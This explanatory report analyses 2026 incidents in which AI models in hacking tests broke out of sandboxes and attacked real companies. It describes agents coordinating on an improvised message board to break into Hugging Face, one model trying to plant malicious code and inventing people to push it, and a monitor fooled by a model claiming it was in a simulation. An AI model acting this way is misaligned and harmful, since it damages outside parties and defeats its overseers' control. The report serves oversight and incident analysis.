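In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had made the scope clear. Its later experiments were less encouraging. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

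The Mythos 5 run contained almost 1,900 actions, so for most of it an instruction in the opening prompt would have been very far back. The experiment may still underestimate the value of such an instruction, because it began after the model had started down a harmful path, and a rule in the opening prompt could have influenced which path it took. Stating the scope takes little effort and probably helps, but it's a poor substitute for closing the connection.

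### A real name and a missing target

The Opus 4.7 test simulated a malicious employee trying to steal from a medium-sized company's database. Irregular's engineers gave the company a name that matched a real web address. Irregular attributed the match to "human oversight". It said that it typically checks names for overlaps, but the check missed this site, which wasn't widely known. It added that someone can register a matching address after a test has been designed.

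The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that Irregular had given three different explanations: a process failure, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing. He argued that only one could be the actual cause and that Irregular hadn't identified which.

The first two seem partly compatible, since a person doing a hasty search could easily miss an obscure site. But obscurity is a weak excuse, because anyone can look up whether a web address is registered, however few people visit it. The timing matters more, because a better initial check would have caught the address only if it was already in use when Irregular designed the test. If it came into use later, only a repeated check would have caught it. Irregular now proposes to recheck names before each run, which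 would cover both cases if the check is good enough.

Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and then found a real company with the same name on the internet. The matching name gave the model a plausible reason to attack that company. On a sealed network, the match would have been harmless because the model could not have reached the real company.

The research model lost its target partway through the task because someone had configured the evaluation environment to shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model then went looking for its target elsewhere. An automatic shutdown is a reasonable precaution against forgotten machines, but the people who designed this test had apparently not planned for a model that was still working when the time ran out.

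Giving the model a way to quit might have prevented this. Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of discovering that the target was gone, although the replays covered only one incident. The Opus 4.6 case also suggests that being able to quit matters. That model broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task, but Anthropic had not yet investigated the incident in depth when it reported it.

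### One contractor, four AI companies

The other three companies' cases closely resemble the Opus 4.7 incident. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular notified it on 29 July of a test in which OpenAI's models were told they were offline but had internet access. A fictional target's name matched a real web address, and a model broke into the real site. OpenAI distinguished this from its models' earlier break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because those models had escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas the connection in Irregular's test was already open.

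Meta gave fewer details. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Meta as saying that its model had exploited a vulnerability in an outside company's service. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

Google was the last to confirm its case, in September. Its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, again during a test in which a fictional company had the same name as a real one. Sabin reports that Gemini stopped as soon as it identified the companies as real. It took no information from them, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). The Google executive quoted by Sabin referred only to a "training partner", but an Irregular spokesperson confirmed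 that the same security issues had led to the incidents at Google and the other AI companies.

Irregular's involvement in all four companies' cases is therefore well established, but how far the cases amount to a single incident is more doubtful. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the public mistook one supplier's problem for a series of separate breakouts. Irregular went further, writing that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents.

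That explanation fits the cases with a matching name, but it can't be right for all of Anthropic's. Anthropic reported that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and only one had the name problem. As Woodward told The Record, "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". If several environments had open connections, Irregular had to inspect all of them, because removing one faulty scenario would not have solved the problem.

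Constantin treats the affair mainly as a failure of supplier management. This is a fair criticism of the AI companies as well as of Irregular, because the companies could have tested Irregular's environments before running their models in them. It was also a common-cause failure, because the four companies had different staff and models but all relied on Irregular to keep the tests isolated.

### When the connection was deliberate

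Disconnecting every test from the internet would make some less useful. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports Irregular's argument that some internet access is necessary because real attackers use the internet too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had accepted this reasoning and deliberately left internet access on.

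According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. It gave them internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' classifiers. In 10 runs, models took 19 actions that AISI hadn't authorized. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

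AISI's rate of 10 runs in 122, about 8%, isn't really comparable to Irregular's 1 in 10,000, because the tasks and the mix of models differed. AISI's runs also influenced one another, because one agent left behind public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI knew about the connection and intended it, so a check that it was working as intended would have passed. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, less capable models, and by its own account it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It knew how to restrict network access, because it already did so in detail in all its other evaluations.

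This case also involved a configuration error. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. This made the task seem impossible, much as the missing target did in Anthropic's case. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with the right instructions.

AISI's experience also shows that defining a test's scope can leave gaps. OpenAI reports that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they couldn't. But nobody had told the agents what they could and couldn't do on the open internet. AISI had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with safety training.

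### When each side relies on the other

A second organisation can make a test safer by providing a second check, but if each organisation leaves the checking to the other, nobody does it. A single company that knows it's on its own would probably do better in that case.

The division of work made it easy for each company to rely on the other, though the published accounts don't prove that either did so consciously. Anthropic knew what it had told the model, and Irregular was better placed to know how the machines were connected, so someone had to compare the two to notice the contradiction.

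Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions together with its customers. This would help if the two sides had expected different things. But if someone chose a wrong setting, a shared document that said "no internet access" would have been as false as the prompt was. Catching that kind of error requires testing the connections on the actual machines shortly before the run.

Anthropic has since set requirements for partners that test its unreleased models without safeguards, and says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible rule for both companies, provided that each one actually checks whether test environments are connected to the internet. Woodward criticised Irregular's account for giving no dates or named owners for its corrective measures. Without a named owner, each company could again expect the other to do this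 check.

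## How warning signs were missed or not acted on

A warning prevents harm only if a system records something unusual, a person or program looks at the record, someone works out what it means, and someone escalates it to a person with the authority to stop the work, who then decides whether to do so. Before OpenAI's incident in July 2026, staff noticed some of the trouble and described it correctly, but the leaders who later dealt with it either hadn't heard about it or didn't see why it mattered. At Anthropic, nobody looked at the record of one incident for about seven months.

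### What OpenAI's staff saw and decided

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) escaped the sandbox for one of OpenAI's hacking tests, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face's systems to try to do better on the test. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must exploit software flaws. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that gives dates for most of what its staff noticed and did.

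| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing went on |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network; responders traced it to ExploitGym and to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
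| 5 July | A shared software service had crashed the night before; responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in | They took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
| 6 July | The leaders in charge of the response did not recognise the message board or its significance | Staff brought a rebuilt service online, blocked the known weaknesses and reported a flaw to the software's maker |
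| 7 July | No new warning | Staff restarted the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual activity at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | Credentials that OpenAI had found matched ones taken in the break-in | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and announced its involvement |

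By 27 June, the tool had recorded the scanning, and people had investigated it and worked out that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. Eight days later, the leaders dealing with the crash were unaware of this or didn't understand it. The information got lost inside OpenAI, among people whose job was to respond to such problems.

OpenAI hasn't explained why the on-call staff let the test continue. Hacking tests are meant to produce scanning and break-in attempts, so the alert probably looked routine once staff traced it to ExploitGym. That would explain their response to the scanning but not to the message board, because OpenAI intended agents on separate tasks to be isolated from one another. Who made the decision is also unclear, because OpenAI wrote only that the staff "advised" against stopping the test. OpenAI plans to settle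 who can pause a test and who can approve a restart, which suggests that people weren't sure in June.

In early July staff treated the problem as an ordinary break-in. They removed the exposed credentials, blocked the route the intruder had used and rebuilt the service. That response makes sense against an outsider, but the intruder was OpenAI's own software, which the company started running again a day later. The rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report. By the end of 8 July agents had reached the internet again and started a new board.

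Stopping the test on 27 June probably wouldn't have prevented the breach by itself. OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests in early July, and the agents still got out afterwards through previously unknown flaws. A pause helps only if people use it to find out what the agents have been doing.

Acting promptly on the late-May observation might have changed the model that led the attack, as well as its environment. Part of that model's training took place while the message board and the internet access were available, and OpenAI later found that the training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task.

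### Monitoring that didn't cover these tests

The security tool was working, since it raised the alerts of 27 June and 19 July. But the earlier tests lacked monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the text in which it reasons through a task) for signs of misconduct. OpenAI said these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", although it already had them on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. The published evidence does not show that OpenAI had disconnected its monitoring.

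That describes a gap in coverage, and OpenAI doesn't mention anyone switching a monitor off. It did deliberately run the tests without classifiers, which people may have confused with switching off a monitor.

OpenAI also wrote that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is probably too favourable, because for its review the company had made the monitors better at detecting this type of behaviour by using what it could only have learned from the incident.

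A day's notice would also have been much less than OpenAI already had, since the late-May observation came about six weeks before the breach and the June alert came two weeks before. OpenAI hadn't acted on the earlier warnings, so it might not have acted on one from better monitors either, although an alert that wakes someone at night is harder to overlook than a remark from another team.

### A warning that reached the executives

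At least one warning reached senior executives. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, describes emails that two employees sent them months before the breach, warning that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed.

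The executives answered the concern, so it wasn't quite ignored, but they gave the release date priority. This failure was different from the one in June. Better escalation wouldn't have fixed it, because the warning had already reached people who could act. In the executives' defence, the warning was a general worry about monitoring and, as far as the article shows, didn't point to a particular flaw, though it did turn out to concern a real gap.

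An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting. Outside security researchers who had found ways to read OpenAI staff's internal messages told the *Times* that the company initially disregarded their reports too.

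Whether employees keep sending such warnings depends partly on what they think will happen to them if they do. In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In a joint letter, the three wrote that the dismissals were making colleagues "afraid to speak". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information and did not link the dismissals to the incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, the outside research group that helped to investigate.

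Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of OpenAI's employees probably can't either. If the company has good reasons but keeps them private, a cautious employee might still conclude that raising concerns is risky.

### Anthropic's first search

Anthropic found its four incidents by going back through old transcripts, the records of what its models did and reasoned during each run.

The first search, in July, covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet. Because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly, it relied on AI agents to search them. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests that had also been connected to the internet. Staff came across the set in August while putting files together for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, which dated from January.

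The fourth incident came to light because someone was preparing the same material for another purpose. The first search depended on Anthropic knowing which tests might have been connected, and not knowing this had helped cause the incidents. Anthropic could have tested the search by checking a random sample of the transcripts it had left out for signs of a live connection. A sample of a few hundred would almost certainly not have included the harmful run itself. But if the search had missed many transcripts from the same connected machines, the sample might well have included some of them, which would have shown that the search was incomplete.

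Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan for traces of internet use, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

### Seven runs among 9.2 million flags

Seven harmful runs among 9.2 million flagged transcripts is about one in 1.3 million. When the base rate is this low, even an accurate reviewer raises mostly false alarms.

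A reviewer who recognised all seven harmful runs and wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in a thousand would do better than most people on a dull task, but would still raise about 9,200 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,300 would point to something serious. For half of the alarms to be real, the reviewer could raise only seven false alarms across all 9.2 million transcripts.

Human reviewers could not have read all the transcripts. At one minute per transcript, it would take one person about 153,000 hours, or roughly 85 years of full-time work. Long runs, such as the one in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, would take much longer than a minute to review.

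Live monitoring can be easier than these numbers make it look. Anthropic deliberately searched broadly, and a web address in a transcript is usually harmless. The narrower July search found three incidents, involving six harmful runs, among 141,000 transcripts. That rate of one in 23,500 was more than fifty times the rate in the wider search, but the narrower search missed one incident. A company can reasonably use both approaches. It can closely watch the small group of tests that are supposed to be offline, where any outside connection is suspicious, and occasionally search everything else in case it wrongly left some tests out of that group.

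A monitor that raises fewer false alarms may miss more real cases. Anthropic tested whether its new safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that can block a model's actions as it works caught the behaviour reliably. But another kind, which reads chains of thought afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 run, the one that worried Anthropic most. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true and concluded that nobody was being harmed. OpenAI's on-call staff may have made a similar error on 27 June. In both cases, the innocent explanation that it was only a test was partly true but didn't account for all the evidence.

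### What Axios counted

On 26 September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents. Anyone who remembered Anthropic's earlier figure of four could have concluded that the companies had been hiding thousands of break-ins.

The article uses "incident" much more broadly than that, to cover any case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as trying to get around a monitor. This includes failed attempts and some cases from tests in which staff deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents had no known effect on the outside world.

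Even a low rate of misbehaviour can produce such a total. Mills reports that the companies conduct at least hundreds of thousands of test runs, and 2% of 500,000 runs would be 10,000 incidents. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, although Anthropic had designed the tasks to be impossible to solve from inside it.

Other ways of counting would give far smaller totals. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that separates incidents from hazards. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classifies the case as an incident because users had suffered harm. Most of the Axios cases wouldn't meet that standard. Many also wouldn't be security incidents in the sense used here, because a failed attempt to get into a system doesn't give anyone access.

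Failed attempts are useful warnings. On 8 May an OpenAI agent with an impossible task tried to get internet access through the shared service and failed. Nobody was harmed, so a strict count of incidents would leave it out. Less than three weeks later, other agents succeeded. A company that investigates only harm would have started too late, but if it treated 20,000 failed attempts as equally urgent, it would struggle to find the few that matter. It would be more helpful to publish separate totals for failed attempts, successful ones that stayed inside the company, and those that reached outsiders.

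Nobody has published such a breakdown, and the companies may not have one yet. According to a Reuters report carried by CTech, OpenAI and outside experts were still going through logs from earlier in the year, months after the events, to reconstruct what had happened. Reuters couldn't determine how many further incidents they had found. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

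### How clear the signs were at the time

OpenAI's technical report concludes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" from its staff, while its blog post from the same day says they "should have". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI's wording supports, since an earlier response might have failed, as the one in July did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* is closer to the evidence. It says the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs, and some did go unseen while others were seen but not acted on.

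The table of key events at the end of the technical report makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. Its 18 entries before 5 July read like a steady build-up, but they all describe things that agents did, and investigators reconstructed much of this afterwards. By OpenAI's account, staff noticed trouble only twice in that period, in late May and on 27 June, and the table includes neither occasion. It also leaves out the alerts that came to nothing. OpenAI hasn't published how many there were, so it's hard to judge how much the June alert stood out.

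Some of what happened is excusable, because people tend to see an outcome as more predictable once they know it (hindsight bias). It would be unfair to expect the team in May to foresee an attack on another company. When the alert arrived in June, the staff on call had good reason to expect a false alarm, since most alerts are false.

That defence weakens once people have investigated. On 27 June the responders knew that agents were communicating through a channel nobody had given them, and in May a team had seen agents using the internet without permission. Staff didn't need to predict the breach to recognise that neither was supposed to happen. A rule requiring them to report any such violation to a named person would have worked without foresight.

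The restart on 7 July is the hardest decision to defend, because by then OpenAI had evidence that an intruder had taken over part of its research systems during a hacking test. Staff had some reason for confidence, since they had blocked the known weaknesses, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service had failed on 6 July. But failed attempts by a known route are weak evidence that the service could contain a program whose task is to find new ones. Before restarting, someone should have asked what the agents had been doing for the past month, and the June responders could have answered in part.

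OpenAI's new rules make pausing the default for the most severe alerts. Responders have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This will sometimes interrupt harmless research, so the rule is practical only if OpenAI classes few alerts as most severe. Under this rule, responders on 19 July would have had until about 12:33, assuming that the alert had counted as most severe and reached them at once. They began stopping the tests about five hours after that, and in the meantime agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's own systems.

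## Why the same kinds of mistake recur

Even a careful team will eventually publish something by accident if it releases often enough. Suppose one step in a release depends on a person, who gets it wrong once in 1,000 releases. A team that releases every working day repeats the step about 260 times a year. The chance of getting it right every time is 0.999^260, or about 77%, so the chance of at least one mistake in a year is about 23%. Over five years it is about 73%.

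The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an illustration. A real rate would depend on the step, the tool and the person's workload, but at any fixed rate, the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of releases.

| How often the team releases | Releases a year | Chance of at least one bad release | Average number of bad releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 12 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Once a week | 52 | 5% | 0.05 |
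| Every working day | 260 | 23% | 0.26 |
| Four times every working day | 1,040 | 65% | 1.0 |
| Ten times every working day | 2,600 | 93% | 2.6 |

The person is equally careful in every row. A team that moves from weekly to daily releases has to cut the step's failure rate to a fifth to keep the same yearly risk.

The table probably overstates the danger for the busiest teams, because few people would do a manual step ten times a day without automating it. Frequent releases also tend to be smaller, which makes each one easier to check. Teams in between, which release often but still rely on someone to remember a step, are more at risk. Anthropic may have been one of them in March 2026, since Cherny said Claude Code's release process had a few manual steps.

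The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but a faulty packaging rule can make every later release bad until someone corrects it. Claude Code's source leaked at least twice in about 13 months. With daily releases and independent errors at 1 in 1,000, the chance of that would be only about 3%, so either the true error rate was much higher or the weakness behind the first leak was still there for the second.

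### What older studies of internet services found

Long before today's AI companies existed, *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) analysed failures at three large internet services and found that operator error was the largest cause at two of them. Configuration errors were the largest category of operator error. The data came from staff problem-tracking databases at two of the services and from post-mortems of major failures at the third (Oppenheimer and Patterson, *Studying and using failure data from large-scale Internet services*). Oppenheimer and colleagues thought better maintenance tools would help staff diagnose and repair problems faster.

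*An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Zuoning Yin and colleagues, 2011) examined 546 errors, 309 from a commercial storage product and 237 from four open-source systems. Depending on the system, 70% to 86% of the errors were mistakes in setting a parameter. Only 38% to 54% of those mistakes involved a value that clearly broke a rule about what the setting could contain. The rest were legal values that did the wrong thing. A program that checks only whether each value is legal would have accepted them, just as it would accept "public" as the setting for a store of confidential drafts.

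Haryadi Gunawi and colleagues found a smaller role for configuration in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016). They collected news reports and public post-mortems on 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. Configuration made up about 10% of the causes they could identify, behind upgrades at 16%. Operators hadn't necessarily improved since 2003. Staff logs record ordinary mistakes, but companies can choose how much to admit in public, and many of the public reports gave no cause.

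These studies are now old, and they mostly concern services that stopped or malfunctioned. Customers complain about an outage within minutes, but a storage area that is open to everyone still works normally for its owner, so even a complete log of the problems staff noticed would leave out many exposures.

### Errors in recent breach data

Verizon's 2026 breach report, which covers disclosed data rather than outages, calls the persistence of misconfiguration among the top employee errors "rather concerning". Publishing errors, Verizon's term for mistakenly putting private data on a public server, are not far behind. Anthropic's exposed drafts could arguably count as either. Developers, system administrators and ordinary users made the most errors, and Verizon notes that the first two groups usually have access to more data.

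None of this gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many releases and configuration changes went right. The trend is also doubtful, since Verizon's *Miscellaneous Errors* suggested that a sharp rise in errors in an earlier edition might reflect people becoming more careless or new organisations starting to contribute data.

Verizon's figures on repairs are more useful for explaining recurrence because they show how long known faults go unfixed. The outside suppliers in its data took almost eight months to resolve half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions on cloud accounts. The median organisation also had 50% more critical software flaws to repair than a year earlier, and the share that organisations fully repaired fell by 12 percentage points. Organisations may have fallen behind even if they worked as hard as before.

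### Output grows faster than review

AI-written code can create a similar backlog in code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company that uses AI heavily but isn't an AI developer. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer. The company reached the target in the tenth month.

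| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests | 1 (baseline) | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 (baseline) | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

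The percentages understate the growth in changes without human review, because the total number of changes had tripled. If 11% of the original volume had no human review, and later 32% of a volume 3.1 times as large had none, the number of such changes rose about ninefold. The number of changes with a written human comment also rose, by roughly two-thirds, so the reviewers weren't slacking. But the median reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

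The drop in human review had no obvious effect on quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in standards. It is weaker evidence about accidental leaks, because a release with a stray source map still works, so developers are unlikely to reverse it. A steady share of faults also means more faults as output grows. He and colleagues estimate that reversals per developer increased, though more slowly than pull requests. An expert interviewed for Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* said that heavier use of AI goes with more rollbacks of changes already in production.

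Reviewers of open-source AI projects also seem to be spreading their attention more thinly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared code changes from 224 organisations in early 2024 and mid-2026. Regular contributors submitted more code, with a median increase of 183%. In changes that people reviewed, human comments per line fell to 46% of their earlier level where the researchers detected no AI use, and to 36% where they did. Since the amount of code nearly tripled, reviewers may have written about as many comments in total as before.

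According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that if its staff couldn't keep up with Claude's output, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". Two of its managers have described something similar on the Claude Code team. Fung (2026), in *Running an AI-native engineering org*, wrote that verification, code review and security had replaced coding as the team's bottlenecks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*, reported that Cherny said at a conference that once Claude wrote the code, review became the constraint, followed by maintainability and security.

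Anthropic responded by having several instances of Claude review each change before a person approves it. Cherny said this catches "pretty much every bug", but Lichtenberg was sceptical of the "pretty much". Anthropic's code output has grown about eightfold from its 2021–2025 baseline, although the company warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If faults grew in proportion to code, the share that review misses would have to fall by seven-eighths to keep the number of missed faults constant. AI reviewers might achieve that, but Cherny didn't give a miss rate.

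Fung reserves human review for places where expertise matters, such as legal risk and security-sensitive code. This is a sensible use of scarce attention if someone recognises which changes are sensitive, but they may overlook a line missing from a packaging list because it doesn't look like security code.

### Anthropic's month-long freeze

Anthropic also fell behind in checking the tasks it uses to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in artificial environments and receives a reward when it succeeds. If an environment has a fault, the model may learn to get the reward by cheating. This case is unusually well documented and shows what happens when people build things faster than they can inspect them, although a faulty environment isn't itself a security incident.

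According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 its teams were producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, even though it had expanded its checks from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every environment. A person had to judge each environment the system flagged, and faults were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them. Anthropic also discovered that some training runs had accidentally used the model's chain of thought. It avoids doing this because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic traced the accident to several misconfigurations and found other problems in code that had grown messy.

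In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while the environments' creators tested and repaired them. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs. These environments were already in production, so earlier checks had missed the faults or nobody had dealt with them. Anthropic hasn't published how many were serious.

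A freeze helps because it stops new work from arriving, but it doesn't change how fast the backlog grows afterwards. Suppose a company builds 120 environments a week and can inspect 100. After six months it has a backlog of 520. A four-week freeze clears 400 of them, but 20 weeks later the backlog is 520 again. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that rebuilding the review process mattered more than the pause.

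More inspection capacity doesn't help if people ignore the results. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It didn't say when or why this happened. A reviewer with a long queue and many past false alarms could easily come to treat dismissal as normal. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, which will probably slow each decision unless the warnings also become more accurate.

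The freeze is evidence that AI companies do not always choose speed. In the same month, Anthropic also began a company-wide security effort, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Yet it later acknowledged that this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where its July incidents originated.

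### Why rare errors and near misses teach little

A check for a rare error looks useless most of the time. If the error occurs once in 1,000 releases and a team makes 260 releases a year, the check will find something about once every four years. Many of the engineers will have changed jobs by then. In the meantime, the check takes a few minutes every day, and whoever removes it gets an immediate and visible benefit.

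Fung gives her team explicit permission to question and abandon old processes. Her example is a weekly meeting in which people looked at their laptops except when speaking, and cancelling it was surely right. But a check that finds one error every four years can seem just as pointless to the people who perform it. She also recommends that managers track how quickly new staff become productive, how long a pull request takes and how many changes AI assisted with. Dropping a safety check would not worsen any of these measures, and it might shorten the time per pull request. Fung warns against confusing output with success. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output.

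People may carry on despite a known problem because they are under pressure to release, but also because they have come to see the problem as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). From 1981, engineers on the space shuttle programme found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design didn't allow for any damage, but the shuttle had returned safely, so they analysed the damage and concluded that this amount was acceptable. When later flights came back with worse damage, they judged it against the new standard instead of the original one. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules, while gradually changing what they counted as normal.

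Each safe flight was evidence that the seals could tolerate some damage, but much weaker evidence than it seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the disaster. Even if each flight had carried a 1 in 50 chance of catastrophe, the chance of completing all 24 safely would have been about 62%.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but, by luck, didn't. People often read it as proof that the safeguards work rather than as a warning. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, participants judged a manager whose space mission had escaped failure by luck about as favourably as one whose mission had simply succeeded. They rated the same manager much lower when the mission failed.

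Near misses also tend to go unrecorded. Of the 1,757 employee-error incidents that Verizon counted, all but seven involved confirmed disclosure of data. Someone must have closed many more misconfigured data stores before an outsider looked inside, but organisations have little reason to report these cases and may never find out about them.

After the July incidents, Anthropic searched the transcripts of recent internal tests and found some near misses of its own. It reports that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, none of which led to a system outside the sandbox being compromised. Each was a chance to discover weak isolation without harming anyone, but the company ran this search only after models had broken into real systems.

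Normalisation of deviance explains only some of the AI companies' incidents, because people can't get used to something they haven't noticed. By their own accounts, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines were online. The idea fits OpenAI better, since its staff twice saw agents using an improvised message board and let testing continue. It also partly fits AISI, which kept internet access on after judging it acceptable for weaker models. But the published accounts don't show staff lowering a standard step by step, which is what Vaughan found at NASA.

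New staff may also never hear about an earlier near miss. New engineers on the Claude Code team ship code within their first week, according to Fung, and the team now asks Claude many questions that people once asked the code's author. Cherny acknowledged that some new engineers meet their colleagues less as a result, and said that Anthropic encourages them to program in pairs. If nobody wrote down why an odd-looking check exists, Claude may not be able to explain it. There is no public evidence that such gaps in knowledge caused any of the incidents, but they would make it easier to repeat one.

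### Are AI companies worse than other software firms?

These cases can make AI companies look unusually careless, but testing that would require comparing their incidents per release (or per test run) with those of other software firms of similar size and growth. Both groups would need to use the same definition of an incident and search equally hard for their own mistakes.

Because the errors are rare, such a study would also have to be large, and a handful of famous leaks can't settle the question. To distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 2 in 1,000 with the usual statistical confidence, it would need about 25,000 releases from each group, or almost 100 company-years per group if each company releases every working day.

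The available figures, such as Wiz's survey of leaked secrets, don't compare AI companies with others. Bodkin and colleagues studied only AI projects, so they can't show whether reviewers of other open-source software comment more. The company in He's study had the same trouble keeping up with review, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to AI developers. But that is only one company, and the researchers chose it because it had embraced AI.

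Verizon compares industries but has no category for AI companies. Depending on its main business, an AI company might fall under "information", where insiders were involved in 11% of breaches, or under "professional" services, where the figure was 3%. The figure for healthcare was 19%, and employee errors have been among that industry's top three types of breach for as long as Verizon has kept track. Hospitals may be more careless with data than software firms, or they may have to report more of their mistakes. Verizon warns that differences in reporting rules and sample sizes affect such comparisons.

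Publicity also makes AI companies look worse. Researchers and journalists examine their products closely, whereas a source map from an accounting software company would be unlikely to attract millions of views. Anthropic also found its hacking-test incidents by searching its own records, and a company that never searched would have had none to disclose.

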